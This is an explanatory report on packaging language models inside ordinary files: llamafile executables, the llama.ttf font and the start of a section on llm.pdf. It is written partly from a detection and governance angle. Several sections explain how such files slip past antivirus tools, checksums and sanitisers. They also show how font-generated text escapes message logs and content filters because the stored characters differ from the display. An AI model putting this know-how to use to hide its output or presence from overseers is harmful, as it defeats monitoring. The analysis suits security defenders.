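# Language models embedded in ordinary files: how it works, and why it is hard to detect and govern

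## What a language model consists of, and how opening a file can run it

A language model is a computer program that continues text. The largest ones, which chatbots such as ChatGPT rely on, run in data centres, but many smaller ones are free to download and can run on an ordinary laptop. Every model consists of a long list of numbers and a much shorter program that calculates with them. Both parts are ordinary data, so they can be stored in many kinds of file. Programmers have put working models into a typeface (llama.ttf), a PDF document (llm.pdf) and single executables that need no installation. A person who opens such a file may start a language model without noticing. Other files hold only a model's numbers, and opening them does not run the model.

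### Weights, tokens and the engine

The numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. Training sets their values through a long process of automatic adjustment on a large body of text, and they then stay fixed in ordinary use. A person cannot read any meaning from a single weight.

The model works on tokens, which are pieces of text such as short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model scores every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes about a hundred passes through the weights.

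A log from rbitr's small open-source program *llm.f90* lists the parts of a model with 1.1 billion weights and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The first block has 65,536,000 weights, 2,048 for each token, and turns a token's number into a list of 2,048 values. These lists pass through 22 layers of identical shape, each with its own tables of weights. A last block of 65,536,000 weights turns the result into 32,000 scores. The weights listed in the log total 1,100,048,384. When prompted to continue a sentence about leaving knitting forums, the program produced a passable paragraph in 22.5 seconds, at 4.2 tokens a second.

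The inference engine is the program that reads the weights and does the calculation. It can be tiny because nearly all of its work is multiplying and adding, in the same order for every token. The 22 layers use different numbers but the same procedure, so one loop of code can run them all. What the model has learned about English or knitting forums is stored in the weights. The engine that rbitr wrote compiles to roughly 100 kilobytes and needs no other software, while the knitting model's weights, at 32 bits each, take up 4.4 gigabytes, about 44,000 times as much.

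Other engines are just as compact. SourceForge's *llama2.c* page describes an engine by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as a C program of 700 lines. Karpathy, quoted in *A Go port of llama2.c*, calls it a weekend project and says it is short because he hard-coded one model architecture and one number format. Engines in everyday use are far bigger. The Debian Linux package that contains *quantize*, a conversion tool for the widely used llama.cpp engine, holds 348,634 lines of C++. Much of that code supports different processors, models and options. A small engine need not be slow. On a single processor core, rbitr measured 7.3 tokens a second against 7.4 for llama.cpp, though this was one developer's test on one machine.

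### How large the weights are

For anyone who wants to pack a model into a file, then, the engine costs almost nothing and the weights are the difficulty. Their size follows from a simple formula:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

The division by eight is there because a byte has eight bits. For three model sizes it gives:

| Parameters | 32 bits | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
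| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 million | 60 MB | 30 MB | 15 MB | 7.5 MB |
| 135 million | 540 MB | 270 MB | 135 MB | 67.5 MB |
| 9 billion | 36 GB | 18 GB | 9 GB | 4.5 GB |

Moving right in the table means quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits but loses some quality. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes how llama.cpp does this. The simplest 4-bit scheme splits the weights into blocks of 32 and stores one scale for each block, plus a whole number from −8 to 7 for each weight. To recover a weight, the engine multiplies its whole number by the scale. If the scale is 0.02, a weight of 0.113 is stored as 6 and recovered as 0.12. Each bit removed roughly quadruples the variance of this rounding error. A GGUF file, the format llama.cpp reads, holds the quantised weights and a description of the model.

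Real files are somewhat larger than the formula gives, because they also store the scales and keep some blocks of weights at higher precision. The llama.cpp documentation lists 8.5 bits per weight for its 8-bit format and 4.89 for a popular 4-bit one, measured on a model with 8 billion parameters.

File sizes on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, match the formula closely at high precision and less closely at low precision. Karpathy's *tinyllamas* includes a 15-million-parameter model at 32 bits that takes 60.8 MB, almost exactly the predicted size. For a 135-million-parameter model, bartowski's *SmolLM2-135M-Instruct-GGUF* lists 271 MB at 16 bits and 145 MB at 8 bits, but the 4-bit variants take between 91 and 105 MB, compared with a predicted 67.5 MB. Even the nominal 2-bit file takes 88.2 MB. This is probably partly because the blocks that stay at higher precision, such as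 the table of tokens, make up a larger share of a small model. At 9 billion parameters, Tin Nguyen Lab's *Qwen3.5-9B-GGUF (Q4_K_M)* takes 5.68 GB, compared with a predicted 4.5 GB. At 4 bits, a fair rule is to add a quarter to the formula's result for a large model and between a third and a half for a very small one.

Reducing an 8-billion-parameter model from 16 bits to 4 loses very little quality. Kurt ran Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through five standard tests, and the average score was 69.47 at 16 bits, 69.41 at 8 bits and 69.15 in the popular 4-bit format, which is about 69% smaller than the original. Differences of a few tenths are probably noise, since two of the 5-bit versions scored slightly above the original. In the smallest 3-bit version, however, the average fell to 65.49, and the score on school mathematics problems dropped from 77.63 to 68.31. Kurt tested no small models,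 and the result may not carry over to them. The company TheStageAI makes a similar claim for its own *Qwen3.5 9B* files, which come in four sizes from 3.21 to 9.53 GB. The recommended 5.06 GB version supposedly keeps about 100% of the original's score on a test of following instructions.

Until 2023, language models of around 125 million parameters could rarely keep up coherent English for more than a few words. *TinyStories* (2023) trained models on synthetic stories that use only words a three- or four-year-old would understand. With fewer than 10 million parameters, these models wrote several paragraphs of consistent story in almost perfect grammar. Karpathy trained his 15-million-parameter model on the same stories. A 15 MB file can therefore hold a model that writes fluent children's stories, but a more general assistant needs at least hundreds of millions of parameters, and more often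 billions. Modest hardware can run the lower end of that range. A model with 0.8 billion parameters at 8 bits writes about 8 tokens a second on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board hobby computer, according to *Pre-built llamafiles*, a list of ready-made models from the company Mozilla.ai.

### File formats, and the instructions inside them

A file is a sequence of bytes, and a file format is the convention that determines what those bytes mean. The same bytes can be a picture when read by one program and gibberish when read by another. Software can identify a file's format in several ways. The simplest is to check the extension, the .gif or .pdf at the end of the name, but anyone can change that by renaming the file. A better way is to check the first few bytes, because many formats begin with a fixed signature. Every GIF image, for example, starts with the characters GIF87a or GIF89a. The most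 thorough way is to parse the file, which means reading it by the format's rules to see whether it makes sense. But parsing is slow, and programs often accept files that break the rules slightly. A successful parse also doesn't rule out that the file is valid in another format.

Some file formats only describe content. A plain bitmap image, for example, lists colours for a viewer program to display. Many other formats can also contain instructions, usually so that documents can respond to the reader or calculate something. Web pages contain JavaScript, Word documents can contain macros, PDF forms can check what a user types into them, and fonts can contain small programs that adjust the shapes of letters. *Where the Polyglots Are* (Koch, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Microsoft's compiled help files, which look like manuals but can run system commands when somebody views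 them.

A model file can contain instructions as well as numbers. Alongside the 60.8 MB file of plain numbers, karpathy offers the same weights in a second file of the same size, in a Python format called pickle. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object. Loading the file means following those instructions, which its maker wrote and which can name functions for Python to call. Hugging Face lists three such names for this file and marks it as safe.

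Carefully designed programs run instructions from files of unknown origin in a sandbox, where code can calculate and use some memory but can reach the disk, the network or other programs only through functions that the surrounding program provides. Browsers sandbox the JavaScript of every web page. They also sandbox WebAssembly (Wasm), a portable low-level code format into which a programmer can translate an engine written in C.

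A sandbox may not stop an embedded model from running. Once the weights are in memory, inference needs memory and processor time but no disk or network access, and many sandboxes allow a fair amount of both. Wasm in its original 32-bit form can address at most 4.3 GB of memory, which is too little for the 9-billion-parameter model even at 4 bits but ample for the two smaller ones in the table. Sandboxes are better at restricting how the model's output is used. Text that a model produces inside a document window cannot delete anything unless the surrounding program passes it to something that can.

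### Storing a model and running one

Opening a file can run a language model only if there is storage for the weights, an engine that can read them, and a host program that starts the engine. The host program is the application that opens the file, such as a PDF reader or a browser. For an executable file, the host is the operating system.

Karpathy's file of plain numbers has the storage but neither of the others. Double-clicking it runs nothing, though the computer may prompt the user to choose a program to open it. The 100-kilobyte engine by rbitr can start, but it has nothing to calculate with until the user points it to a file of weights. Mozilla.ai's *llamafile* combines an engine and weights in one executable, which the operating system starts. On macOS, Linux and BSD systems, however, the user must first run a command (chmod) that gives the file permission to execute, according to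 *Pre-built llamafiles*.

A file stores a model if it contains the weights. Opening the file runs the model only if the program that opens it also starts an engine on those weights. Inspecting the file alone cannot always show whether this will happen, because the engine may already be on the computer, as part of the host program or another application. In that case, the same file could run the model on one computer but not on another.

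A polyglot file is valid in two or more formats at once, and what it does depends on the program that opens it. Koch and colleagues describe a demonstration file that was both a PDF and a TIFF image. It showed a bank transfer when opened as a PDF, and the same transfer with a much larger sum when opened as a TIFF. Because the bytes were the same in both cases, a digital signature on the PDF version was also valid for the TIFF version. Polyglots are possible because many formats allow extra data, for instance after the end of an image or inside a comment.

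Steganography hides data inside other data to conceal its presence. A common method overwrites the last bit of each colour value in a photograph, which changes the colours too little for the eye to see. At three bits per pixel, a 12-megapixel photograph can hold 4.5 MB, which is not enough for the 15-million-parameter model at 4 bits. The resulting file is still valid only as a picture. Koch and colleagues distinguish polyglots from steganography by the program needed to read the second content. A standard program for the second format can open that content in a polyglot, while only a companion program can extract an encrypted payload from a picture. Opening a polyglot in a different application can therefore be enough to start an engine, whereas weights hidden in a photograph remain unused until someone runs the extractor.

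## llamafile: a model packaged as one executable file

llamafile is an open-source tool that joins an inference engine and a model's weights into a single program file. People use the same name for the files it produces. Justine Tunney, a programmer, developed it with Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and Mozilla released it in November 2023. Hood and Tunney (2023), in *Introducing llamafile*, gave the example of a 4 GB GGUF file that becomes a program for six operating systems, with nothing to install. The engine inside is llama.cpp. Cosmopolitan Libc, an earlier project of Tunney's, lets a programmer compile a C program once and run the result on all six systems.

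Mozilla gave its reasons in a launch essay, *llamafile*. At the time, running an open-weight model could mean downloading source code, installing many Python packages and finding the right version of Nvidia's software. Mozilla wanted it to be as easy as double-clicking an app. It also wanted people to have a chatbot that works offline, that no company can listen in on, and whose behaviour nobody can change without the user's knowledge. Hood and Tunney added that model formats keep changing, but a file that carries its own matching engine will keep working. The project collects no usage data, according to the release notes for Mozilla's *llamafile v0.8.2*.

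The first version largely did what Mozilla promised. *llamafile is the new best way to run an LLM* (Willison, 2023) describes a test on the day of the release. Willison downloaded a 4.29 GB file containing LLaVA 1.5, a model that accepts images as well as text. He gave the file permission to run, started it and opened a chat page in his browser. On his M2 Mac, the model generated about 55 tokens a second and sensibly described a photograph of a plant. He also tried the engine without weights, a 4.45 MB file about a thousandth the size of the complete one.

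People have since put llamafile to some ordinary uses. *Beyond the Cloud* (2025), an assessment of local models for translators, tested llamafile and other programs. Tunney, the developer, has claimed on her website, justine.lol, that files in the underlying executable format get hundreds of thousands of downloads a month on sites like Hugging Face.

### What happens on launch

Windows programs begin with the letters MZ. Linux, macOS and the BSD systems use other signatures for programs, but they can also run shell scripts, which are lists of text commands. Justine Tunney (2020) found a way to make one file work as both a Windows program and a shell script, by starting it with `MZqFpD='`. Windows recognizes the MZ and reads the bytes after it as the program's header. A Unix shell reads the same characters as an instruction to store the quoted text that follows in a variable named MZqFpD.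 That text includes the binary header, and the commands for the shell to run come after the closing quotation mark. Tunney called this format an Actually Portable Executable, or APE. According to Justine Tunney (2023), the maintainers of POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, changed their rule about binary data in shell scripts to allow this.

The project's documentation page *Technical details* describes the launch on Linux. The shell runs a script at the top of the file, which extracts a loader program of about 8 kilobytes into a temporary folder. The file contains two builds of the engine, one for Intel and AMD processors and one for ARM. The script picks the right one, and the loader maps it into memory and starts it. The engine then opens the llamafile again as data and maps the weights into memory. On Windows the file runs directly as a native program, without the script or loader,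 though the user may first have to add .exe to its name.

When a program maps part of a file with the function mmap, the operating system makes that part appear as if it were already in memory. It reads each page of the file, typically 4,096 bytes, only when the program first uses it, as Justine Tunney (2022) explains for the loader. A 4 GB llamafile can therefore start without first copying 4 GB. This saves time only at startup. Most models use nearly all their weights for every token, so the computer must read almost the whole file from disk to generate the first token, and it still needs enough memory to hold the file.

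The maker of a llamafile can also turn mapping off. The sample settings for a 0.6-billion-parameter model in *Creating llamafiles* include `--no-mmap`, which makes the engine read the weights into memory instead.

### Why the weights sit in a ZIP archive

A llamafile ends with a ZIP archive. ZIP programs look for an archive's table of contents at the end of the file, so they can open the archive even though a program comes before it. A llamafile is therefore a polyglot of at least three formats: a Windows program, a shell script and a ZIP archive.

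ZIP archives normally compress their contents, but the format also allows uncompressed files, and llamafile stores its weights this way. The engine can then map the weights into memory and use them directly from the file. If they were compressed, the engine would first have to decompress them into a second, full-sized copy in memory.

The weights must also start at the beginning of a page, because some graphics processors, including Apple's, accept data straight from a mapped file only if it begins on a page boundary. Suppose pages are 4,096 bytes long and the weights would otherwise start at byte 5,000,000. The packing tool inserts 1,216 bytes of padding so that they start at the next boundary, byte 5,001,216. No existing ZIP program had an option for this, so the developers wrote about 500 lines of code to do it.

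llamafile attaches the weights in a ZIP archive rather than a custom format, and *Technical details* gives easier access as a reason. Any ZIP program that supports ZIP64, the extension for very large files, can read the archive. On Linux or macOS, the command `unzip -vl` followed by the file's name lists the contents. On Windows, a user can change the extension to .zip and open the file like any other archive. For the 0.6-billion-parameter example, the list would include Qwen3-0.6B-Q8_0.gguf, the complete set of weights under its usual name, and a small text file called .args. This file contains the settings the engine uses on launch, such as which weights to load and how much text the model can take into account. Anyone can extract the weights and run them with another engine.

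Making a llamafile requires no programming. According to *Creating llamafiles*, a user takes the engine, a GGUF file from a site such as Hugging Face and a text file of settings, and combines them with the packing tool zipalign.

### The 4 GB limit on Windows

Windows does not run executables larger than 4 GB, which usually means 2³² bytes, or 4.29 GB in decimal units. The table applies the size formula at exactly 4 bits per weight and at 4.89 bits, the actual average of the popular 4-bit format.

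| Parameters | Exactly 4 bits | 4.89 bits | Fits in a Windows executable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 4.28 GB | Barely |
| 8 billion | 4.0 GB | 4.89 GB | Only below about 4.3 bits per weight |
| 13 billion | 6.5 GB | 7.95 GB | No |

At 4.89 bits per weight, a model with exactly 7 billion parameters leaves about 15 MB for the engine and everything else. Hackaday (2023) reported that of the three models Mozilla offered at launch, only LLaVA would run on Windows. Its file, which contains a 7-billion-parameter model, was 30 MB under the limit, according to *Troubleshooting*. Mistral-7B was nominally the same size, but its file was too large. WizardCoder, with 13 billion parameters, was also too large. To fit, a 13-billion-parameter model would have to average about 2.6 bits per weight, which would probably reduce its quality considerably.

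Users may not be able to tell from the error message that a file exceeds the 4 GB size limit. In *Why Do Some Work and Some Do Not?*, gjnave reported a message that the app could not be run, and "Access Denied" in the terminal, even though the file permissions were correct. gjnave suspected the size limit, and a developer's reply also pointed to it.

The limit applies to the program file, not the data it reads. A Windows user can download the engine without a model and keep a larger model next to it in a GGUF file, although the engine and model are then separate files. According to *Supported Systems*, the user can also run the llamafile inside Windows Subsystem for Linux, a Microsoft feature that runs Linux programs on Windows. Linux and macOS users can run much larger llamafiles directly if their computers have enough memory.

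### Version 0.10.0 and later

The company Mozilla.ai later took over the project and announced in *llamafile Returns* that the code needed refactoring and newer features from llama.cpp. It rebuilt the core from scratch for version 0.10.0, released in March 2026. Help Net Security's *Llamafile, Mozilla’s portable LLM runner, gets GPU support and a rebuilt core* (2026) lists ready-made files from 1.6 GB, for a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters, to 19 GB, for one with 27 billion. Other files contain OpenAI's gpt-oss 20b, the Swiss model Apertus 8B and Ministral 3 3B. The 1.6 GB file is about twice the size that the formula gives for 0.8 billion parameters at 8 bits. The part of the model that processes images and the support code for graphics processors probably account for the difference.

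A user can chat with these models in a terminal window, give them single commands, or run them as a web server that other programs can call. Some accept images, and a companion program transcribes speech. Version 0.10.0 also supports tool calling, in which the model writes a request in a fixed format and another program carries it out. According to *llamafile Reloaded*, this version can also replace Anthropic's online service, so that the programming assistant Claude Code works with a local model. Through Claude Code, the local model can change the user's files.

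The rebuild left out some older features at first. Help Net Security noted that version 0.10.0 had no support for graphics processors on Windows and no sandbox. Version 0.10.4 restored the sandbox, according to Phoronix's *Mozilla AI Releases Llamafile 0.10.4 With New Transcribefile Built On Transcribe.cpp*.

The next release, which Mozilla.ai describes in *llamafile v0.10.5*, added two large models. Ternary Bonsai 27B fits 27 billion parameters into around 6 GB by restricting each weight to −1, 0 or +1, which takes about 1.58 bits. It is still too large for a Windows executable. Laguna-S-2.1 has 118 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion of them for each token, which speeds it up without reducing its size. At 4 bits per weight it would need 59 GB, more memory than most laptops have.

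Earlier llamafiles could not run either model, even though both were already available as GGUF files, because their built-in llama.cpp was too old to support them. As Hood and Tunney promised, an old llamafile should keep running the model it came with, but its engine will not gain support for new ones and will keep any security flaws it had when the file was packaged.

### What an administrator or a scanner can see

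An unmodified llamafile is easy to recognise because it starts with `MZqFpD` and its archive lists a GGUF file by name. Running it also leaves files behind. On Linux and similar systems, the loader stays in a temporary folder as `.ape-1.10`. On Macs with Apple processors, the first launch also builds a small graphics module and stores it in a `.llamafile` folder. Mozilla.ai asks people who share llamafiles on Hugging Face to state the engine version so that others can check where the program part came from.

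According to Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats*, the company's scanner for AI models identifies the format and then raises an alert if it finds a non-standard block of code that would run when someone uses the model. The company also recommends checking the parts that all llamafiles share against known checksums or digital signatures. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file's bytes, and almost any change to the bytes changes it. This should work for official releases, but the scanner would need a checksum for every version. Anyone who compiles the engine from source would also have a legitimate file that matches none of them. The check does not cover the weights or the settings, which differ from file to file.

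Even a verified llamafile may run code from elsewhere. When the engine looks for a library to operate an Nvidia or AMD graphics processor, it searches the llamafile's folder before the llamafile itself. The developers chose this order so that users can substitute a library they have built. But someone else who can place a file in that folder may also be able to change what the program does, and a scan of the llamafile alone would not reveal the change.

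The sandbox offers limited protection. Browsers impose a sandbox on a web page from outside, whereas llamafile restricts itself after it has started. In server mode on Linux, it can answer incoming connections but cannot open new ones, change files or start other programs, according to *Security*. It can still read any file the user can, unless a stricter option is turned on. The sandbox has no effect on Windows or macOS, and llamafile skips it when using a graphics processor or running in the default mode, which combines a chat window with a server. More fundamentally, the maker of a malicious llamafile can remove the sandbox. *Security* acknowledges this and suggests running untrusted llamafiles in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps a program away from the real one.

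A model can be packaged as a program without such a recognisable format. *Compiling Code LLMs into Lightweight Executables* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) presents Ditto, a method that compresses a code-writing model and generates an inference program for that model alone. Ditto then compiles the program with faster routines for the most demanding calculations. Such an executable does not need llama.cpp, a GGUF file or a ZIP directory, so a scanner that looks for these would probably miss it.

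### Antivirus warnings

Several security products have blocked llamafiles. In the Hugging Face discussion *llamafile*, one user reported that Windows had stopped a download with a virus message, and another that the antivirus program Bitdefender had quarantined the file. The project replied that scanners sometimes flag executables that contain weights. It could not get Microsoft to clear these files because Microsoft's form for reporting false alarms has an upload limit. The project promised only that Windows Defender would not flag the engine without weights, and advised users to download the engine and the weights separately.

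CrowdStrike, a security product that many companies install on employees' computers, may stop a llamafile as soon as it starts. *Troubleshooting* tells users to ask for an exemption. A Mac may also refuse to open a llamafile because it cannot verify the developer. If the usual button for allowing the file does not appear, *Troubleshooting* suggests a command that turns off all such checks, starts the llamafile and turns the checks back on after the user quits. Following this advice may be acceptable for a file from Mozilla.ai, but a malicious file could come with the same instructions.

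These few reports do not show how often scanners block llamafiles, or that any of the products recognised a language model. In *Wacapew.C!ml*, ijohn07 gave the name of the alert that Windows Security raised for a 3-bit version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The "!ml" ending usually means that Microsoft's machine-learning classifier found the file suspicious, not that the file matched a known virus. The alert appeared only when ijohn07 added .exe to the file's name. The developer's solution was to leave the name unchanged, download the engine on its own, and use it to open the llamafile as data.

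## llama.ttf: a model inside a font

Unlike a llamafile, which is openly a program that the user has to start, llama.ttf is a font that the user only has to select in a text editor. Søren Fuglede Jørgensen, a mathematician, published it in June 2024. The file contains an inference engine and a small model that writes children's stories. An editor built on the right software displays a row of exclamation marks as the continuation of a story. On the project's page, *llama.ttf*, Jørgensen calls this a silly hack, but suggests it could bring text generation to any editor or email program without the vendor's help. The project has remained a demonstration, and Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* lists its code as archived, with the last change in January 2026.

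### Text shaping

A text file stores characters as numbers. In the Unicode standard, for example, the exclamation mark is number 33. To display the text, software turns these numbers into glyphs, the shapes that a font contains. Text shaping is the step that chooses the glyphs and works out where each one goes. English mostly uses one glyph per letter, but many fonts draw the "ffi" in "office" as a single joined glyph, called a ligature. Arabic letters change shape depending on their neighbours.

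HarfBuzz is an open-source library that many applications use to convert text into glyphs. It handles text in runs, which are stretches in the same font, language and script. The word "office" has six characters, at positions 0 to 5. If the font has an "ffi" ligature, HarfBuzz returns four glyphs and labels them 0, 1, 4 and 5, the positions where they begin in the original text. An editor needs these labels to place the cursor and identify the selected characters. The stored text doesn't change, so copying the word still gives all six letters.

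The font supplies the rules for all this in tables with four-character names. The table `cmap` matches characters to glyphs, `glyf` holds the outlines, and `GSUB` lists glyphs to substitute for others, including ligatures. Substitution rules alone are enough for a simple game. Fontemon, which Jørgensen's page links to, is a Pokémon-inspired game in a font. The player types letters, and the rules replace the typed text with a picture of the next scene. But the font's maker has to draw every scene in advance.

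### Shaping code in the font

In July 2023, HarfBuzz 8.0.0 introduced an experimental feature that lets a font include its own shaping program in WebAssembly (Wasm), according to HarfBuzz's *Overview of changes leading to 8.5.0*. It was meant to give font designers more freedom than the standard rules allow.

HarfBuzz's *The web assembly shaper* documents the procedure. If this shaper is available, HarfBuzz checks the font for a table named `Wasm` and, if it finds one, passes the text to the program in that table. The program must contain a function named `shape`, which HarfBuzz calls with five integers. Three refer to the font, the run of text and a shaping plan, and the other two describe optional font features the user has turned on. The program copies the run into its own memory, replaces the character numbers with glyph numbers and positions, and writes the result back. It returns zero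 for failure or any other number for success.

The font's maker decides what the program calculates in between. One example in the documentation shifts every letter by a random amount. Valdemar Erk, whose talk inspired Jørgensen, showed a font that runs Tetris. Unlike Fontemon, such a program can compute what to display while the user types.

The program runs in a sandbox. HarfBuzz's documented functions let it read and change the run, look up glyphs and their widths, copy data from the font and print debugging messages. None of them opens a file or a network connection, so a model in a font has no documented way to send the text it reads anywhere. The program also cannot change the outlines of letters, decide where lines break or affect text in another font.

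With one command, HarfBuzz's addTable.py script combines an existing font and a compiled Wasm program into a new font.

### From exclamation marks to a story

llama.ttf is a 60 MB download, almost all of it the 32-bit weights of a TinyStories model with 15 million parameters. The engine and the weights are both part of the Wasm program. The rest of the file is an ordinary typeface.

llama.ttf is a valid font and, unlike a llamafile, not a polyglot. The font format allows additional tables, and software can skip any it doesn't recognise. The Wasm program would be a valid file if extracted, but the whole file isn't valid Wasm because it begins with a font header. A check for files that belong to two formats would therefore not flag llama.ttf.

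Jørgensen compares the trigger to a ligature, the single joined shape that an ordinary font substitutes for letters such as "ffi". llama.ttf responds to certain "magic symbols" by starting the model. In the demonstration video, which Willison describes in a post also titled *llama.ttf*, Jørgensen types "Once upon a time" and then dozens of exclamation marks, which turn into a continuation of the story.

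The editor passes the whole run of text, including the exclamation marks, to HarfBuzz, which calls the font's program. The program runs the model with the opening words as the prompt. It then looks up the glyph for each letter of the generated text and returns these glyphs in place of the ones for the exclamation marks, and the editor draws them.

Suppose the model continues with a comma and the words "there was". That makes 11 characters, including the spaces, so they could take the place of 11 exclamation marks:

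| | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Stored in the document | Once upon a time!!!!!!!!!!! |
| Displayed on the screen | Once upon a time, there was |

"Once upon a time" occupies positions 0 to 15. The displayed comma would be labeled 16, the position of the first exclamation mark. If the user clicks just after the comma, the cursor lands between the first and second exclamation marks. The editor receives the words "there was" only as glyph numbers, which are indexes into this font's list of shapes, and it doesn't need to translate them back into characters.

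In Esfahbod's source code for the shaper, HarfBuzz waits for the font's program to finish and sets no time limit. The editor has to wait too, unless it shapes text in the background. After a successful call, HarfBuzz keeps the program in memory so that it does not have to load 60 MB again whenever the user types a letter. The model may still have to run again, because each new exclamation mark changes the text being shaped.

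Speed probably limits the size of the model more than storage does. The font format records the length of a table as a 32-bit number, so one table can hold about 4 GB, just enough for a 4-bit model with 7 billion parameters. But that model would need about 470 times as much computation per token as Jørgensen's, while the user waits for a line of text to appear. Making the font smaller is more realistic. With Jørgensen's model stored at 4 bits per weight, the font would be smaller than many Chinese and Japanese fonts.

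### Where the font works

Hackster's article *A Font of Knowledge* claimed that llama.ttf works in any application that uses HarfBuzz, including Google Chrome. If that were true, the font would also work in Android, Firefox, Microsoft Edge, LibreOffice, Adobe Photoshop, the Amazon Kindle and the PlayStation, which are all on HarfBuzz's own list of users.

But an application can use HarfBuzz without the Wasm shaper. Developers choose whether to include the shaper when they compile HarfBuzz, and it has been off by default since its introduction. It also needs a separate library, wasm-micro-runtime, to execute the code. Without the shaper, HarfBuzz ignores the `Wasm` table and shapes the text by the ordinary rules, so the exclamation marks appear as typed.

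Jørgensen's page states this condition. It says the font can generate text in any "Wasm-enabled HarfBuzz-based application" and explains how to get one. Linux distributions do not normally include the shaper, so the user compiles HarfBuzz with the option `-Dwasm=enabled`, compiles wasm-micro-runtime, and lists both libraries in LD_PRELOAD, a setting that makes an application load them in place of its usual ones. The text editor gedit and the image editor GIMP then support the font without modification.

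The default has not changed since. HarfBuzz's *meson_options.txt*, from the Debian package of version 12.3.2, still sets the Wasm option to "disabled" and describes it as experimental. HarfBuzz's *meson options*, from Android's copy of the library, has the same setting. Debian and Google could override it when they compile the library, so these files show only the default, not what every device contains. The latest notes, HarfBuzz's *Overview of changes leading to 14.3.1* (2026), list a small improvement to the Wasm shaper in August 2026 but no change to the default.

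Firefox's source code includes the Wasm shaper, which may be one reason for the confusion, but the compiler leaves it out unless Mozilla sets the `HAVE_WASM` option. Nobody appears to have reported a release of Firefox or Chrome with the shaper turned on. HarfBuzz's developers invented the `Wasm` table, and applications that use the text systems built into macOS and Windows don't depend on HarfBuzz. Those systems, Apple's CoreText and Microsoft's DirectWrite, do their own shaping.

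A program can also support such fonts without containing HarfBuzz. rustybuzz, a version of the library written in the programming language Rust, has its own code for running a `Wasm` table. In harfruzz, a related library, the feature is optional and off by default, according to Lib.rs' *Cargo Features*. An administrator therefore can't tell from the name of the shaping library alone whether an application would run llama.ttf, and has to find out how its developers compiled it.

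The state of the shaper's code gives vendors some reason to leave it off. A comment about running it in several threads at once reads "Umm. Make this threadsafe. How?!" According to another comment in Esfahbod's code, applications might crash if a font returns position labels they don't expect. More recent changes to HarfBuzz include fixes for crashes and memory errors in the shaper, and the developers have only now added it to their automatic tests on Linux. Such errors matter more than usual because the shaper runs code supplied by the font, which may come from a stranger.

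### What browsers remove from web fonts

A web page can supply its own fonts, and the browser downloads and uses them without asking the visitor. If browsers ran the code in these fonts, a visitor could start a model just by opening a page. Web pages can already run Wasm through JavaScript, but people would be less likely to look for it in a font.

Fonts were a security concern for browsers long before llama.ttf. The software that draws fonts originally handled files that users had chosen to install, and its developers didn't expect attacks. Web fonts exposed it to files from any site. ManKier's *Package opentype-sanitizer* gives this as the motivation for the OpenType Sanitizer (OTS), which is part of both Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome) and Firefox. According to its design document, OTS reads a downloaded font, checks it and writes a new version for the browser to use.

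The copy of OTS in Firefox's source code first rejects files over 1 GB and fonts whose tables overlap or extend past the end of the file. For each table, it then checks whether the browser has special instructions. If not, OTS looks for the table's name in a built-in list. It checks and keeps the table if the name is listed, and drops it otherwise.

`Wasm` is not on the list, so OTS would produce a normal font without the engine or the weights, assuming the rest of llama.ttf passes the checks. OTS can do this without detecting the language model or interpreting the `Wasm` table. It does keep some code, because the list includes `fpgm` and `prep`, which hold the small programs that adjust the shapes of letters.

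The outcome still depends on the browser's special instructions. Older Mozilla source code lets through tables for colour glyphs, SVG images and Graphite, another system for shaping rules. Older Chromium code has a similar list of exceptions. Neither list contains `Wasm`, but a browser maker could add it. Mozilla made a similar change for variable fonts, which can change their weight or width smoothly. In 2017, jfkthame reported in *Allow OpenType Variation tables in downloadable fonts* that OTS was removing the tables these fonts need. Web designers could not test them in Firefox before the change.

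For a web page to run a model through llama.ttf, the browser maker would have to include the Wasm shaper and configure OTS to keep the table. OTS normally handles only fonts supplied by web pages, so it doesn't protect against fonts that a user has installed. In gedit or GIMP, only the missing shaper stops the model from running.

### Stored and displayed text

Willison noted that when Jørgensen copied the story out of the editor and pasted it elsewhere, he got the exclamation marks back. Any other software that works with the document's characters also gets exclamation marks, so a search for a word in the story finds nothing. Saved files and emails contain the exclamation marks too, and a recipient sees the story only with the same font and a HarfBuzz build that runs it.

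This makes the model's output difficult to monitor. A company's message log or a school's filter for forbidden content would normally read the stored characters, which include none of the model's words. A screenshot or printout would show the story, but few organisations keep those routinely. The output is also hard to use for the same reason. Someone who wants to hand in the story as an essay has to retype it or run text recognition on a screenshot.

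bjia56's *translate.ttf*, made a few weeks after Jørgensen's font, contains a translation model and displays English text in German, again through the Wasm shaper. In one demonstration, a film's subtitles are stored in English and appear in German. Unlike a long row of exclamation marks, the stored text is complete and sensible, so a reviewer who reads it has no reason to suspect that the audience sees something else. A mistranslation would appear only on the screen.

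Fonts could display text that differed from the stored text before anyone put a model in one. A font's maker can assign the shape of a B to the letter A, or write a substitution rule that replaces one word with another. In 2015, kojii's *Make OTS passthru GDEF/GSUB/GPOS tables* changed Chromium so that its font sanitizer, OTS, leaves the substitution and positioning tables unaltered. A web page can therefore display words that differ from the ones a visitor copies. But an inspector can list all the possible replacements from the font's tables. A model in a font can instead generate sentences that nobody wrote in advance and that depend on what the user types.

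An investigator would have to run the font on the same text to find out what a reader saw. That may work, because the functions HarfBuzz documents include neither a clock nor a source of random numbers, so a program that starts afresh should produce the same story each time. But HarfBuzz keeps the program in memory between calls. A font could store what the user typed earlier and use it to change the next result, and then the final document would not be enough to reconstruct the display.

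## llm.pdf: a model inside a document

llama.ttf needs a HarfBuzz feature that is off by default. PDF files can also contain programs, and Chrome and Firefox run these by default because ordinary forms depend on them. Evan Zhou's llm.pdf uses this to run a language model inside a document. The file contains an engine and weights, and the reader needs only a suitable PDF viewer and a lot of patience.

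### JavaScript in PDF files

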